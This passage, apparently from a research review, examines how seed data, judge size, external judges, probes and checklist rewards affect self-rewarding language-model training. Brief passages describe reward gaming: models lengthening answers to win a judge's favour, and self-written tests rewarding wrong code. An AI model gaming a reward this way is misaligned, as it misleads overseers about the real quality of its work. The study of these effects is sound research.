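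Training can make a judge less sensitive to its prompt. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a judge built on a 32B Qwen base model and trained on examples with many instruction templates and scoring standards. Its accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed between the benchmark's own English prompt, a simple Chinese prompt and one that resembled its training data. The original evaluation seed data used one fixed template, so it probably did not make the judge less sensitive to wording. Developers still choose the wording before training. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the team tested a small set of templates on the untrained judge and kept the most accurate one.

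### What the instruction seed data passes on

The instruction seed data teaches the base model to answer and supplies most of the examples imitated by the model that writes new prompts, so its topics shape what the trained model practises in every later round. When Yuan and colleagues plotted the texts on a map that places similar ones close together, the generated prompts overlapped well with the instruction seed data.

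Open Assistant contains few reasoning problems, which "Self-Rewarding Language Models" suggests is why the gains in mathematics were small. On AlpacaEval, the win rate improved in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. Between the seed model and the end of round 2, the average MT-Bench score rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other subjects.

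The evidence that mathematics lagged is weaker than it looks. Mathematics, coding and reasoning gained fewer points than the other categories (0.34 against 0.55) but more as a proportion of their starting score (9% against 6%). Mathematics and reasoning each gained 0.45, about as much as writing, while coding gained 0.10. AlpacaEval has only 52 questions on mathematics and logical reasoning, so a win rate on them has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The flat result on those questions is therefore only suggestive, even though the average gain was 10.5 percentage points.

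Two experiments described earlier also suggest that seed topics aren't the whole explanation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the ordinary loop on models built for mathematics and still saw almost no change over three rounds. Wang, He and colleagues took training prompts from the same datasets they tested on, including school mathematics, and accuracy eventually fell. A judge that can't recognise a correct solution won't learn much from more mathematics prompts. No one has yet tested the effect of topics directly by rerunning the original recipe with a different mix of seed topics and everything else unchanged.

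The quality of the example answers also matters, at least for a related method. *Better, Faster* (2026) tested self-training on medical exam questions, in which a model first imitates worked solutions and then trains on its own solutions. Imitating solutions from a smaller, weaker reasoning model made a 3B Qwen model significantly worse. Solutions the model had written itself were usable, and solutions from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, gave better results. Among Qwen models of several sizes, the smaller ones benefited most from QwQ-32B's solutions. Self-training then improved the 3B model whichever seed it had started from, including the one that had made it worse.

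### Varying the number of labels in steps

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing how results change with the amount of seed data, in *Spread Preference Annotation*. They trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with DPO on a small set of answer pairs with known preferences. This seed model then wrote two answers to each new prompt, labelled one as better and trained on the pair, for two or three rounds.

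Their self-judge compares answers using $\Delta$, the log ratio from the DPO loss with the instruction-tuned model as the reference, instead of writing a verdict. The answer whose probability the preference training has raised more gets the label "better". The human labels thus affect the judge directly, by changing the model's probabilities. For the pairs with the least confident labels, the training gives a little weight to the opposite label.

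The team varied the share of UltraFeedback's 60,000 labeled pairs that the loop could use. All four runs had the same new prompts. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the instruction-tuned model scored 7.58% before it saw any labels.

| Labelled pairs at the start | DPO on the labels alone | After two rounds of self-labelling | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 (0.8%) | 7.85% | 10.36% | 2.51 |
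| About 1,000 (1.7%) | 7.68% | 12.36% | 4.68 |
| 2,000 (3.3%) | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.20 |
| About 6,000 (10%) | 11.37% | 18.52% | 7.15 |

The loop's gain grew as the seed increased from 500 to 2,000 labels, then leveled off. The final score kept rising with larger seeds because the model started from a higher score. Seeds of 500 or 1,000 labels hardly improved the model by themselves, but the loop still added a few points. Returns seem to diminish as the seed grows, and there is no sign of a minimum size below which the loop fails.

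The curve is uncertain, however, because scores also depend on which labels are sampled. Kim and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with three different samples of 2,000 labels. After DPO on the labels alone, the three models scored between 8.74% and 9.54%. After two rounds of self-labelling, they scored 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%. The range widened from 0.8 points to 2.6, as might be expected when a model trains on its own judgments. The difference between the runs with 2,000 and 6,000 labels is only 2.3 points, so it could come from the choice of sample alone.

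Answers also grew longer, from 901 characters for the instruction-tuned model to 2,749 after two rounds. The length-controlled win rate should remove most of the advantage of longer answers. MT-Bench scores, which are not corrected for length, improved less in the main run, from 6.81 after DPO on the labels to 6.94 after three rounds.

### The same labels with a written judge

Kim and colleagues also turned their 2,000 labels into examples more like evaluation seed data. Each example contained a prompt, two answers, a question about which answer was more helpful, honest and harmless, and the letter of the preferred one. They trained a copy of the instruction-tuned model on these examples and used it as the judge in an otherwise similar loop.

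Three rounds of training with this judge raised the length-controlled win rate only from 9.03% to 9.28%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.81 to 6.67. Retraining the judge from the latest model in round 2, so that it could improve along with the model writing the responses, gave a win rate of 9.74% instead of 9.49%. When preferences were instead inferred from the model's probabilities, the win rate reached 15.39%, or 14.41% without the correction for doubtful labels.

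The same 2,000 labels were therefore enough for one kind of judge but too few for another. The written judge's examples contained only a letter, without a justification, and the team did not report that judge's accuracy. The ordinary loop on Mistral 7B used about 2,000 full gradings in each of the two studies described earlier, but it doubled the win rate in one and barely changed it in the other. The number of examples alone evidently doesn't determine whether a written judge works.

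A loop can run without any new preference labels if the starting model has already been heavily tuned. Kim and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the seed model and the Mistral base model as the reference, so $\Delta$ measured what Mistral AI's tuning had changed. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59% and the MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.12. That tuning replaced the seed labels, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve without human guidance. The gain was smaller than the gain from even 500 labels, although the starting models differed.

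### How few labels a judge can start from

Two teams studied only the judge. They had a reward model label answer pairs and then train on the labels it was most confident in. Their experiments leave out the half of the loop in which the model writes answers, and even their small seed sets are large compared with the original run's.

He et al. hid most of the labels in a collection of about 700,000 labelled pairs. With Gemma 2B and one round of self-labelling, accuracy on RewardBench rose steadily as the labelled share increased from one sixteenth to the whole. With half the labels, accuracy nearly matched that from training on all of them. Even one sixteenth of this collection is about 44,000 labels, 27 times the size of the original evaluation seed data.

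The starting model mattered more than the number of labels. Llama 3 8B, trained as a judge on 43,750 labels, reached 68.8% accuracy, while Gemma 2B, trained on 175,000, reached 52.4%, barely above chance. After three rounds of self-labelling, Llama reached 84.2% and Gemma 62.5%. Training on all the labels would have given 86.2% and 65.8%, so self-labelling closed 88% of the gap for Llama and 76% for Gemma.

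After its first training, Gemma chose correctly in 90.8% of ordinary chat pairs but in only 36.0% of the difficult ones, which is well below chance. This is a systematic error of a kind that more data can't remove, and it is not visible in Gemma's average. After three rounds of self-labelling, accuracy on the difficult pairs was still 35.7%. He and colleagues attribute the conflict to length, because long answers tend to win in the ordinary set and short ones in the difficult set. Llama improved on both sets. He and colleagues consider a weak start the method's main limitation, since a model that has learned too little from its labels will spread its mistakes. Training only on confident labels reduces the problem.

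Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, started from 15% of the human labels and reached nearly the accuracy of a reward model trained on all of them. They used their reward model to label the remaining pairs, kept those where one answer clearly scored higher and trained the model again. They repeated this with three models on each of four datasets. For Llama 3 8B on conversations about helpfulness, they also varied the seed data.

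| Labels at the start | Self-labelling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% human | No | 56.9% |
| 15% human | Yes | 68.6% |
| 15% by GPT-4o | Yes | 67.6% |
| 60% human | Yes | 71.8% |
| 100% human | No | 70.5% |

Using four times as many human labels added 3.3 points, and replacing human labels with labels from GPT-4o lost about 1 point. A judge trained with self-labelling on 60% of the labels was slightly better than one trained without it on all of them. However, 15% of this dataset is about 11,500 pairs. The starting model had also been trained to imitate the answers that people preferred in a separate 30% of the data, so the 15% wasn't its only source of human preferences.

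The size of the improvement is also suspicious. A judge that was right 57% of the time gained almost 12 points by training on its own labels for data from the same source, nearly closing the gap to a judge trained on true labels. Selecting confident labels can explain some of this gain. More training steps might also explain some, because the seed judge trained only briefly, and Huang, Fan and colleagues report no run that continued on the original 15% for as long as the self-labelled runs. On their largest dataset, where 15% is at least hundreds of thousands of labels, self-labelling added only 2.4 points on average.

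### What 160 examples can bring out

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used the smallest seed of any of these experiments, 160 prompts. It tested whether a model can predict the scores that a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, would give its answers. Each answer received separate scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length of detail.

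Qwen3-4B-Base could already predict the judge's scores to some extent with a few examples in its prompt. The judge's score was among the base model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random. This is a lenient test, since a model that always predicted the judge's most common scores would also beat random guessing. But the result supports the idea that evaluation seed data mostly brings out an ability the model already has from pre-training.

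The training alternated between two stages for 15 cycles. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded the model both for good answers and for accurately predicting the judge's scores. In the second, the model trained on the judge's actual scores for its answers, with the loss applied only to the score digits. On held-out prompts, its average error in predicting the scores fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. A baseline that used only the reinforcement learning stage, with about 5,000 prompts, reached about 1.6.

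The figure of 160 prompts understates the supervision, because the model wrote eight answers per prompt in every cycle and GPT-5.4 scored each of them, about 19,200 in total. The baseline needed about 80,000 scored answers, so the number of judgments fell by a factor of about four. The factor of 31 that Zhang, Shan and colleagues emphasise counts only distinct prompts. They also ran each condition once and used only language models as evaluators, so they did not check the results against human preferences.

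One of their control runs, which dropped the reinforcement learning updates and trained only on the judge's scores, resembles the original test of grading examples. The model predicted those scores better, but its answers didn't improve on one benchmark and became worse on the other three. Learning to grade did not by itself improve the model's answers, just as the evaluation seed data left the answers of Llama 2 70B unchanged. The full method did improve the answers, but GPT-5.4 supplied the reward throughout. Whether a judge trained on so few prompts could supply the labels for its own model's training remains untested.

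## Experiments that replace the model's own judge

If a small model gains little from self-rewarding training because it judges badly, training it on a better judge's labels should help. Several teams have tested this by training the same model with a different judge. An external judge helped where the model's own judgments had been close to guessing, but added little where the model could already judge its own outputs. Some small models also judged much better when researchers gave them narrower questions or read their verdicts differently.

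### External judges for 7B and 8B models

Wang and colleagues repeated their four-round loop on Llama 3.1 8B with an external judge. They used Auto-J, an existing model built for grading, in versions with 6 and 13 billion parameters.

| Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model, before the loop | 8.73% | 5.96% | 6.3% | 4.81 |
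| Self-judge (8B) | 19.92% | 19.69% | 8.8% | 5.66 |
| Auto-J 6B | 20.95% | 22.36% | 10.0% | 5.45 |
| Auto-J 13B | 19.59% | 28.94% | 13.8% | 5.58 |

The 6B judge did about as well as the self-judge. Wang and colleagues conclude that the 13B judge brought significant improvements, and it did on the uncorrected win rate and Arena-Hard, but its lead disappears with the length correction. The nine-point gap between its uncorrected and corrected win rates suggests that training with this judge led the model to write longer answers, which could also have raised the Arena-Hard score.

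The model improved faster at first with the external judges. After round 1, the length-controlled win rate was 16.28% with the 6B judge, 14.59% with the 13B judge and 13.29% with the self-judge. By round 4, the three win rates were within 1.4 points of each other, about one standard error.

Changing the training pairs helped this model more than changing the judge. In the ordinary loop, the best and worst answers became more alike with each round, and the gap between their GPT-4o mini scores shrank ninefold. Wang and colleagues' amended loop therefore also takes bad answers from the seed model and good ones from a temporary, further-trained model. With the 8B model still judging, two rounds of this raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.94%, higher than either external judge achieved in the ordinary loop. Using the 13B judge in the amended loop again gave a better Arena-Hard result (22.4%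 against 14.6%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (19.87%).

An external judge made more difference for the lightly tuned Mistral-7B of Zhou and colleagues, which was right about half the time when it judged its own answers. They replaced its judgments with those of Skywork-Reward, a separate reward model of about the same size. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.18% to 15.91% over three rounds, whereas it had ended where it began when the model trained on its own scores. So this model could learn from its own answers if another model judged them.

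Even so, the gain of 5.7 points with the external judge was less than half the 12.8 points that Wang and colleagues' Mistral 7B gained by judging its own answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reward model performed worse because it was trained on other models' answers and not on those Mistral produced during the loop. The two Mistral experiments therefore differed in more than the judge.

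Neither team replaced the judge of a 3B model, so neither ran the most useful test of whether judging held back the 3B Llama, the one model that failed in the size sweep.

### Larger judges for a 4B writer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the judge's size most widely. They trained models to write short stories and used Qwen3 models in every role. Their reference judge was a 32B model tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes deciding the better story in each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

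The reference judge then labelled about 21,800 more pairs, and the team used these labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They made two judges of each size, one that named the better story directly and one that reasoned in writing first.

Each judge supplied the labels for a 4B writer, which trained with an online form of DPO. At each step, the writer produced two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. The team dropped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out and trained the writer on the rest before the next step. After about 460 steps, the reference judge compared stories from all the runs, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss.

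When the judges answered directly, the 4B writer scored higher with larger judges. Averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, it reached 1467 points with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. The 163-point gap means that the writer trained with the 14B judge would be expected to win about 72% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4B judge. When the judges reasoned first, scores did not rise steadily with judge size. The writer reached 1488 points with the 8B judge and 1437 with the 14B judge.

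The team also trained writers of other sizes with a 4B judge and fitted a formula to all 16 combinations. In the formula, the rating is a linear function of the logarithms of writer size and judge size, with separate slopes for the two kinds of judge.

| Change | Direct-answer judges | Judges that reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the writer's size | +176 Elo (73% expected wins) | +119 Elo (66%) |
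| Doubling the judge's size | +136 Elo (69%) | +116 Elo (66%) |

The formula explains 95% of the variation in these ratings, but it fits six coefficients to 16 data points, and Raychev and colleagues present it as a summary rather than a law. It also obscures how the gain from a larger judge shrinks as the judge grows. Enlarging a direct-answer judge from 4B to 14B added only about 90 rating points per doubling, so the gains must have been steeper among smaller judges. Starting from a 4B writer and a 4B judge, doubling the writer's size added 178 points and doubling the judge's added 46.

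Training the judge mattered at least as much as its size. In a separate set of comparisons, the 4B writer peaked at 476 points when its direct-answer judge was an untrained Qwen3-4B, in effect a frozen copy of the writer's starting model. It peaked at 961 with a judge of the same size trained on the reference's labels, a lead that corresponds to winning about 94% of the time.

The study uses the reference judge's preferences to measure how good each judge is, which makes it a weaker test of judging in general. All the trained judges learned from the reference's labels, and a larger judge may have done better partly because it copied those preferences more closely. The ratings also don't penalise sameness. In the run with a 4B writer and a 4B direct-answer judge, 94% of the best checkpoint's stories opened with the same line. The team had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare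 some of the stories, but only to test direct-answer judges against reasoning ones. It chose the direct-answer side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show that either kind of judge is better.

Accuracy on a fixed test was an unreliable guide to how well a judge trains a writer. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the direct-answer judges at every size, but the direct-answer judges led to higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among checkpoints of one 4B reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than one with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues note that a judge's accuracy on human-written stories may not carry over to a writer's changing output, and that mistakes on some pairs shift the writer more than mistakes on others. This may be why judging accuracy explained so little of the difference between the 7B and 8B experiments.

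### One criterion at a time

To give a five-point score, a small model must decide what a good answer needs, check for it, and add up the result. Two teams supplied the criteria, so the model only had to check whether an answer met them.

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with a list of weighted criteria. The judge read the question, the answer and one criterion, and replied true or false. The answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria that it met. Their method divides this reward among the answer's tokens according to how strongly each influenced the verdict. The judge was usually a frozen copy of the starting model, but they also tried larger models. A 30B model graded the trained models' answers on four sets of test questions.

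| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Itself (1.5B) | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

Training with the self-judge produced 94% of the average gain from training with the 30B judge, although the 30B judge had the advantage of sharing the final grader's model family and size. A simpler version of the method, which rewarded each answer as a whole, still gained 7.4 points on average, so dividing the reward among tokens accounts for only part of the success.

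The same recipe also worked on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained between 3.6 and 5.0 points on each of the four test sets when judging itself. A 3B model from the same release had gained almost nothing in the size sweep, and another run had collapsed. The recipes differ in many other ways, including the training algorithm and the amount of prior tuning, but the result makes it harder to believe that 3B models can't judge.

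*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for long pieces of writing. A 235B Qwen3 model turned each of 32,000 user requests into a checklist of about five or six requirements, some stated in the request and others implied by it. During training, a smaller judge gave each requirement 1 if it was fully met, 0.5 if partly met and 0 if not met. For comparison, the team trained the same writing models with the same judges giving a single overall score. The table shows scores out of 100 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks graded by a separate model.

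| Writer | Judge | One overall score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (44.58 untrained) | Qwen3 4B | 59.57 | 71.30 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 8B | 61.25 | 75.68 |
| Qwen3 4B (72.43 untrained) | Qwen3 4B, the same model | 78.16 | 81.76 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | 79.65 | 82.56 |

The 4B writer gained more from judging its own work with a checklist (9.3 points) than from an 8B judge's overall scores (7.2 points). With checklists, it gained 92% as much from judging itself as from the 8B judge, compared with 79% with overall scores. But for the 1.5B writer, the larger judge's advantage was wider with checklists than with overall scores, so narrower questions don't always make judge size matter less.

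Chen and colleagues attribute the checklist method's advantage to a wider spread of rewards. The judge's overall scores for different answers to the same request were similar, while the checklist scores differed more. The original loop had the same problem, because its judge gave most answers a 4, which left few preference pairs. But half of the checklist method's reward came from a formula that compares an answer's length with a target, so the checklists may not explain the whole gain.

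### Reading a verdict from inside the model

A judge's written verdict may also fail to reflect information the model has computed. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by reading verdicts from the same Qwen3 models in three ways. Each model saw a science question, an answer and one criterion. The first method took the verdict the model wrote. The second compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The third used a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's hidden state, which is the set of numbers the network computes internally after reading the text. The team trained only the probe.

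Agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts was measured by macro-F1, which scores accuracy separately for "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two scores. A judge that always gave the same verdict could score at most 0.5.

| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe | Score of a 4B writer trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
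| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

A probe on the 1.7B model scores much higher than the 8B model's written verdicts, although the 1.7B model looks useless as a judge by its own written verdicts. Model size also matters much less with a probe, where going from 0.6B to 8B raises the score by 0.071, compared with 0.196 for written verdicts.

Xie and colleagues then used each probe's output as the reward for training a 4B writer, Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 0.232 before training. The last column gives its scores after training, as judged by GPT-4o. The 1.7B probe produced the best writer. A writer trained on the 8B model's written verdicts scored lower, at 0.594, and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The two larger probes were more accurate but produced worse writers. Xie and colleagues suspect that these probes gave most answers nearly the highest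 reward, which left the writer less to learn from.

The 1.7B probe had some advantage over the 8B judge because it had learned from 3,766 of GPT-4o's verdicts, and GPT-4o also graded the writers. The 8B judge never saw GPT-4o's verdicts. In a blind comparison, people preferred the probe-trained writer's answers to the untrained writer's in 72 of 100 cases, but the team didn't ask them to compare the probe-trained writer with the one trained by the 8B judge.

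The probe reached 0.767 with only 50 training questions, or about 750 labelled verdicts. A linear classifier could hardly learn to check scientific answers from so few examples, so most of the information it uses was probably already in the model.

### Two signals from one weak model

The probe needed GPT-4o's labels. Zhou and colleagues found better signals in their lightly tuned Mistral-7B, using no outside labels except the grading examples in its seed data. They ran the same three rounds with four sources of labels.

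| Source of labels | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MT-Bench, seed model to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own five-point scores | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% | 5.68 to 5.55 |
| Its own probabilities | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% | 5.58 to 5.91 |
| External reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% | 5.41 to 5.80 |
| Agreement of two of its own signals | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% | 5.39 to 6.18 |

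The second row uses $\Delta$, the log ratio from the DPO loss, to choose the better answer, as Kim and colleagues did. This gained 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the written scores, and the final result is within noise of the external reward model's.

Before any preference training, however, $\Delta$ mostly reflects which answers resemble the instruction seed data, so it is not quite a judgment of quality. That may explain why round 1 brought no gain.

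The fourth row combines two estimates of the probability that the first answer in a pair is better. One is based on $\Delta$. The other comes from showing the model both answers and asking which is better. Zhou and colleagues read this second probability from the model's next-token prediction and averaged it over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. The model trains on a pair only if both estimates favour the same answer. An extra term in the loss pulls the two probabilities together, and the labels are recalculated at every training step instead of once per round.

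Agreement can make labels cleaner even when both signals are weak. If two signals are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and their errors are independent, the pairs on which they agree have correct labels with probability

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

If two signals are each 60% accurate and make independent errors, keeping only the pairs on which they agree would give labels that are 69% accurate but would drop 48% of the pairs. If one signal is random, this filtering doesn't improve accuracy over the other signal. On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found that the pairs on which the signals agreed had more accurate labels than either signal gave alone.

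The lightly tuned model's length-controlled win rate more than doubled. The same method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate from 22.06% to 35.02%, while the ordinary loop had raised it by 0.5 points. The lightly tuned model's answers also doubled in length, but the rise in its MT-Bench score, the largest of the four, suggests a real improvement.

This result also weakens the explanation that Zhou and colleagues' ordinary loop failed because sampling four answers at a low temperature left too little variety to learn from. The agreement method used the same sampling settings and picked only two of the four answers, at random, yet the model evidently still learned from those pairs.

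It is less clear which part of the method produced the gain. Zhou and colleagues repeated round 3 five times, each time leaving out one component, such as the extra loss term or the second prompt wording. The results ranged from 22.43% to 23.84%, compared with 24.92% for the full method and 18.49% at the start of the round. Each component therefore seems to add about 1 to 2.5 points, which is close to the noise, and the model still improves when any one of them is removed. None of these runs restored the written five-point score, so replacing it with probabilities may have mattered most.

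### Whether small models lack judgement

Much of the trouble with small judges seems to lie in how they express a verdict, which a little training can fix. On a second benchmark, of general requests, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model on GPT-4o's verdicts for 417 questions. The accuracy of its written verdicts rose from 51.8% to 90.2%, slightly above the 87.5% of the probe on the untuned model. On the science questions, fine-tuning raised the score of the written verdicts only from 0.443 to 0.708, well short of the probe's 0.835.

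But a better way of reading a verdict can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a model judges worse on problems it can't solve. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant errors in them, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing step. Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a comment about the error and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision with the comment fixed the error, so they knew which revision was better.

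Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then chose between the revisions. It picked the right one 87.7% of the time on requests where it could repair the planted error by itself, and 72.2% of the time where it needed the comment to do so. By the label-noise formula, training on labels with these accuracies teaches preference strengths of 1.96 and 0.95. A model acting as its own judge would therefore provide a weaker training signal on the requests where it has more to learn.

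The second figure is still far above chance, and it may be too low because the judge could also declare a tie. Some errors are harder to notice and to repair, whichever model is judging, so the gap doesn't prove that one weakness causes the other. Gemini 3 Flash isn't a small model, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B struggled to prefer the correct one when it judged its own revisions. The 1B model could likewise hardly solve or judge the logic puzzles.

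Small models may also be poor at deciding what a good answer needs, and the successful self-judges had the most help with this. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used criteria that came with the dataset, and Chen and colleagues used criteria from a 235B model. Neither team had the small model write its own criteria, as it would have to in a loop without outside help.

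## Reports from single small models

Several teams have tried self-improvement methods on a small model without running a larger model for comparison. A success shows that the model was large enough for that recipe, but a failure could come from the model's size, the recipe or the data, and a single report of this kind isn't enough to separate these causes. Most of these teams also departed from the ordinary self-rewarding loop, either by having the model revise its own text or by replacing its written scores with another reward.

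### Constitutional AI on Llama 3 8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3 8B. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 to make models harmless, replacing most human labels with AI feedback based on a list of principles written by people. Zhang first tuned the model to follow instructions. The model then answered harmful questions, criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. Zhang trained it on about 10,000 of these rewritten answers. In the last stage, the model wrote two answers to each question, GPT-4o picked the less harmful one, and Zhang trained the model with DPO on about 5,000 such pairs.

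The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, fell from 71% to 42%. Helpfulness also fell, with the MT-Bench score dropping from 6.05 to 5.46. Nearly all of that loss came in the second turn of the conversation, where the score dropped by a full point.

The final model also showed a kind of collapse, ending some answers with polite closing lines and smileys repeated over and over. Zhang traced this to the rewriting stage, where many of the model's revisions contained repeated emojis that it then learned to imitate. The preference stage was unlikely to fix this because GPT-4o compared the answers only for harm, so a harmless answer with a repetitive ending could still be preferred.

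Zhang concludes that small models may struggle with self-improvement and suggests that the ability emerges with scale, but the experiment is too limited to support claims this broad. Zhang ran no larger model, and filtering the repeated emojis out of the revisions might have prevented the collapse. Zhang proposes this filter but did not try it. GPT-4o did the judging, so the experiment didn't test whether an 8B model can grade its own answers. Other 8B Llama models gained about 10 points of win rate from the ordinary loop.

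### Hints written with the answer in hand

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether small models can explain their own mistakes. They gave eight models with 1.5B to 8B parameters questions in arithmetic, logic and common sense. When a model answered wrongly, they gave it the correct answer along with its own reasoning, and asked for a helpful hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, and models trained to reason gained no more than instruction-tuned ones.

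The 4.4-point gain is measured over all questions, including those the model got right at first and never retried. For a model that started at 70%, it would mean correcting about one mistake in seven. Some of those corrections were probably luck, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any hint.

Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand and found that the long hints were mostly noisy. Many repeated themselves or continued the text of the problem. The similar difficulty matters because hard questions could produce both long hints and wrong answers.

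Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its error when shown the correct answer is unlikely to find it without that answer. This is a reasonable argument about methods that need written feedback, such as the multi-turn revision that failed for the 1B Gemma model. It matters less for the ordinary self-rewarding loop, where a model only has to rank its answers, not explain what went wrong. The study also involved no training.

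### Rewards without a written verdict

The more successful reports on small models mostly avoid written verdicts. In INTUITOR, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the reward is the model's confidence while it writes:

$$\text{self-certainty}(y)=-\frac{1}{T\,V}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

- $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
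- $p_t(j)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ at position $t$.

The reward is zero if the model considers every next token equally likely, and it grows as the probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give a reward of 0.12, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and GRPO makes the more confident ones more likely.

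*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPO, a method that sets an answer's reward to the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. If five of seven solutions to a problem end in 12 and the other two end in 9 and 15, each of the five earns 5/7 and each of the others 1/7. Simple rules check whether mathematical answers match, and a separate 1.5B model compares free-form ones. The team drops questions on which the answers vary widely or barely vary.

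In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had the model write the questions as well. For arithmetic and algebra, a solution gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common of four answers and 0 otherwise. For programming, the model writes five tests along with each problem, and the reward is the share of tests the solution passes. Running the code shows exactly which tests pass, but because the same model wrote them, a wrong program can be rewarded for passing a mistaken test.

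All of these rewards avoid the main problems of the five-point score, because the model needs no evaluation seed data, can't break the required format and doesn't give nearly every answer a 4. But agreement works only when answers are easy to compare, and tests work only for code, so neither suits open-ended chat. Confidence can score any text but measures only how sure the model is.

| Reward | Starting model | Test | Before | After | Trained on true answers |
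|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH500 | 9.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| Confidence | Qwen2.5 3B | MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Most common answer | Qwen2.5 3B | MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Agreement in meaning | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Average of five mathematics tests | 28.1% | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Agreement in meaning | Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU-Pro | 6.8% | 34.1% | 35.2% |

MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiments in the first three rows and say that INTUITOR matches training on true answers. On the 3B model, INTUITOR produced about three quarters of the gain from training on true answers, while training on the most common answer produced all of it. INTUITOR did better on programming, which was not part of the training. It raised the 3B model's score on LiveCodeBench,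 a set of coding problems, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model trained on true answers scored 8.5%.

### How low the starting scores were

Some of the largest gains are measured from starting scores that understate what the model could do. The 1.5B model in the first row solved 0.2% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems before training and 71.1% afterwards. It started as a base model that responded to a chat prompt with repetitive nonsense, so most of its gain probably came from learning to respond coherently. The original loop taught that skill directly through its instruction seed data.

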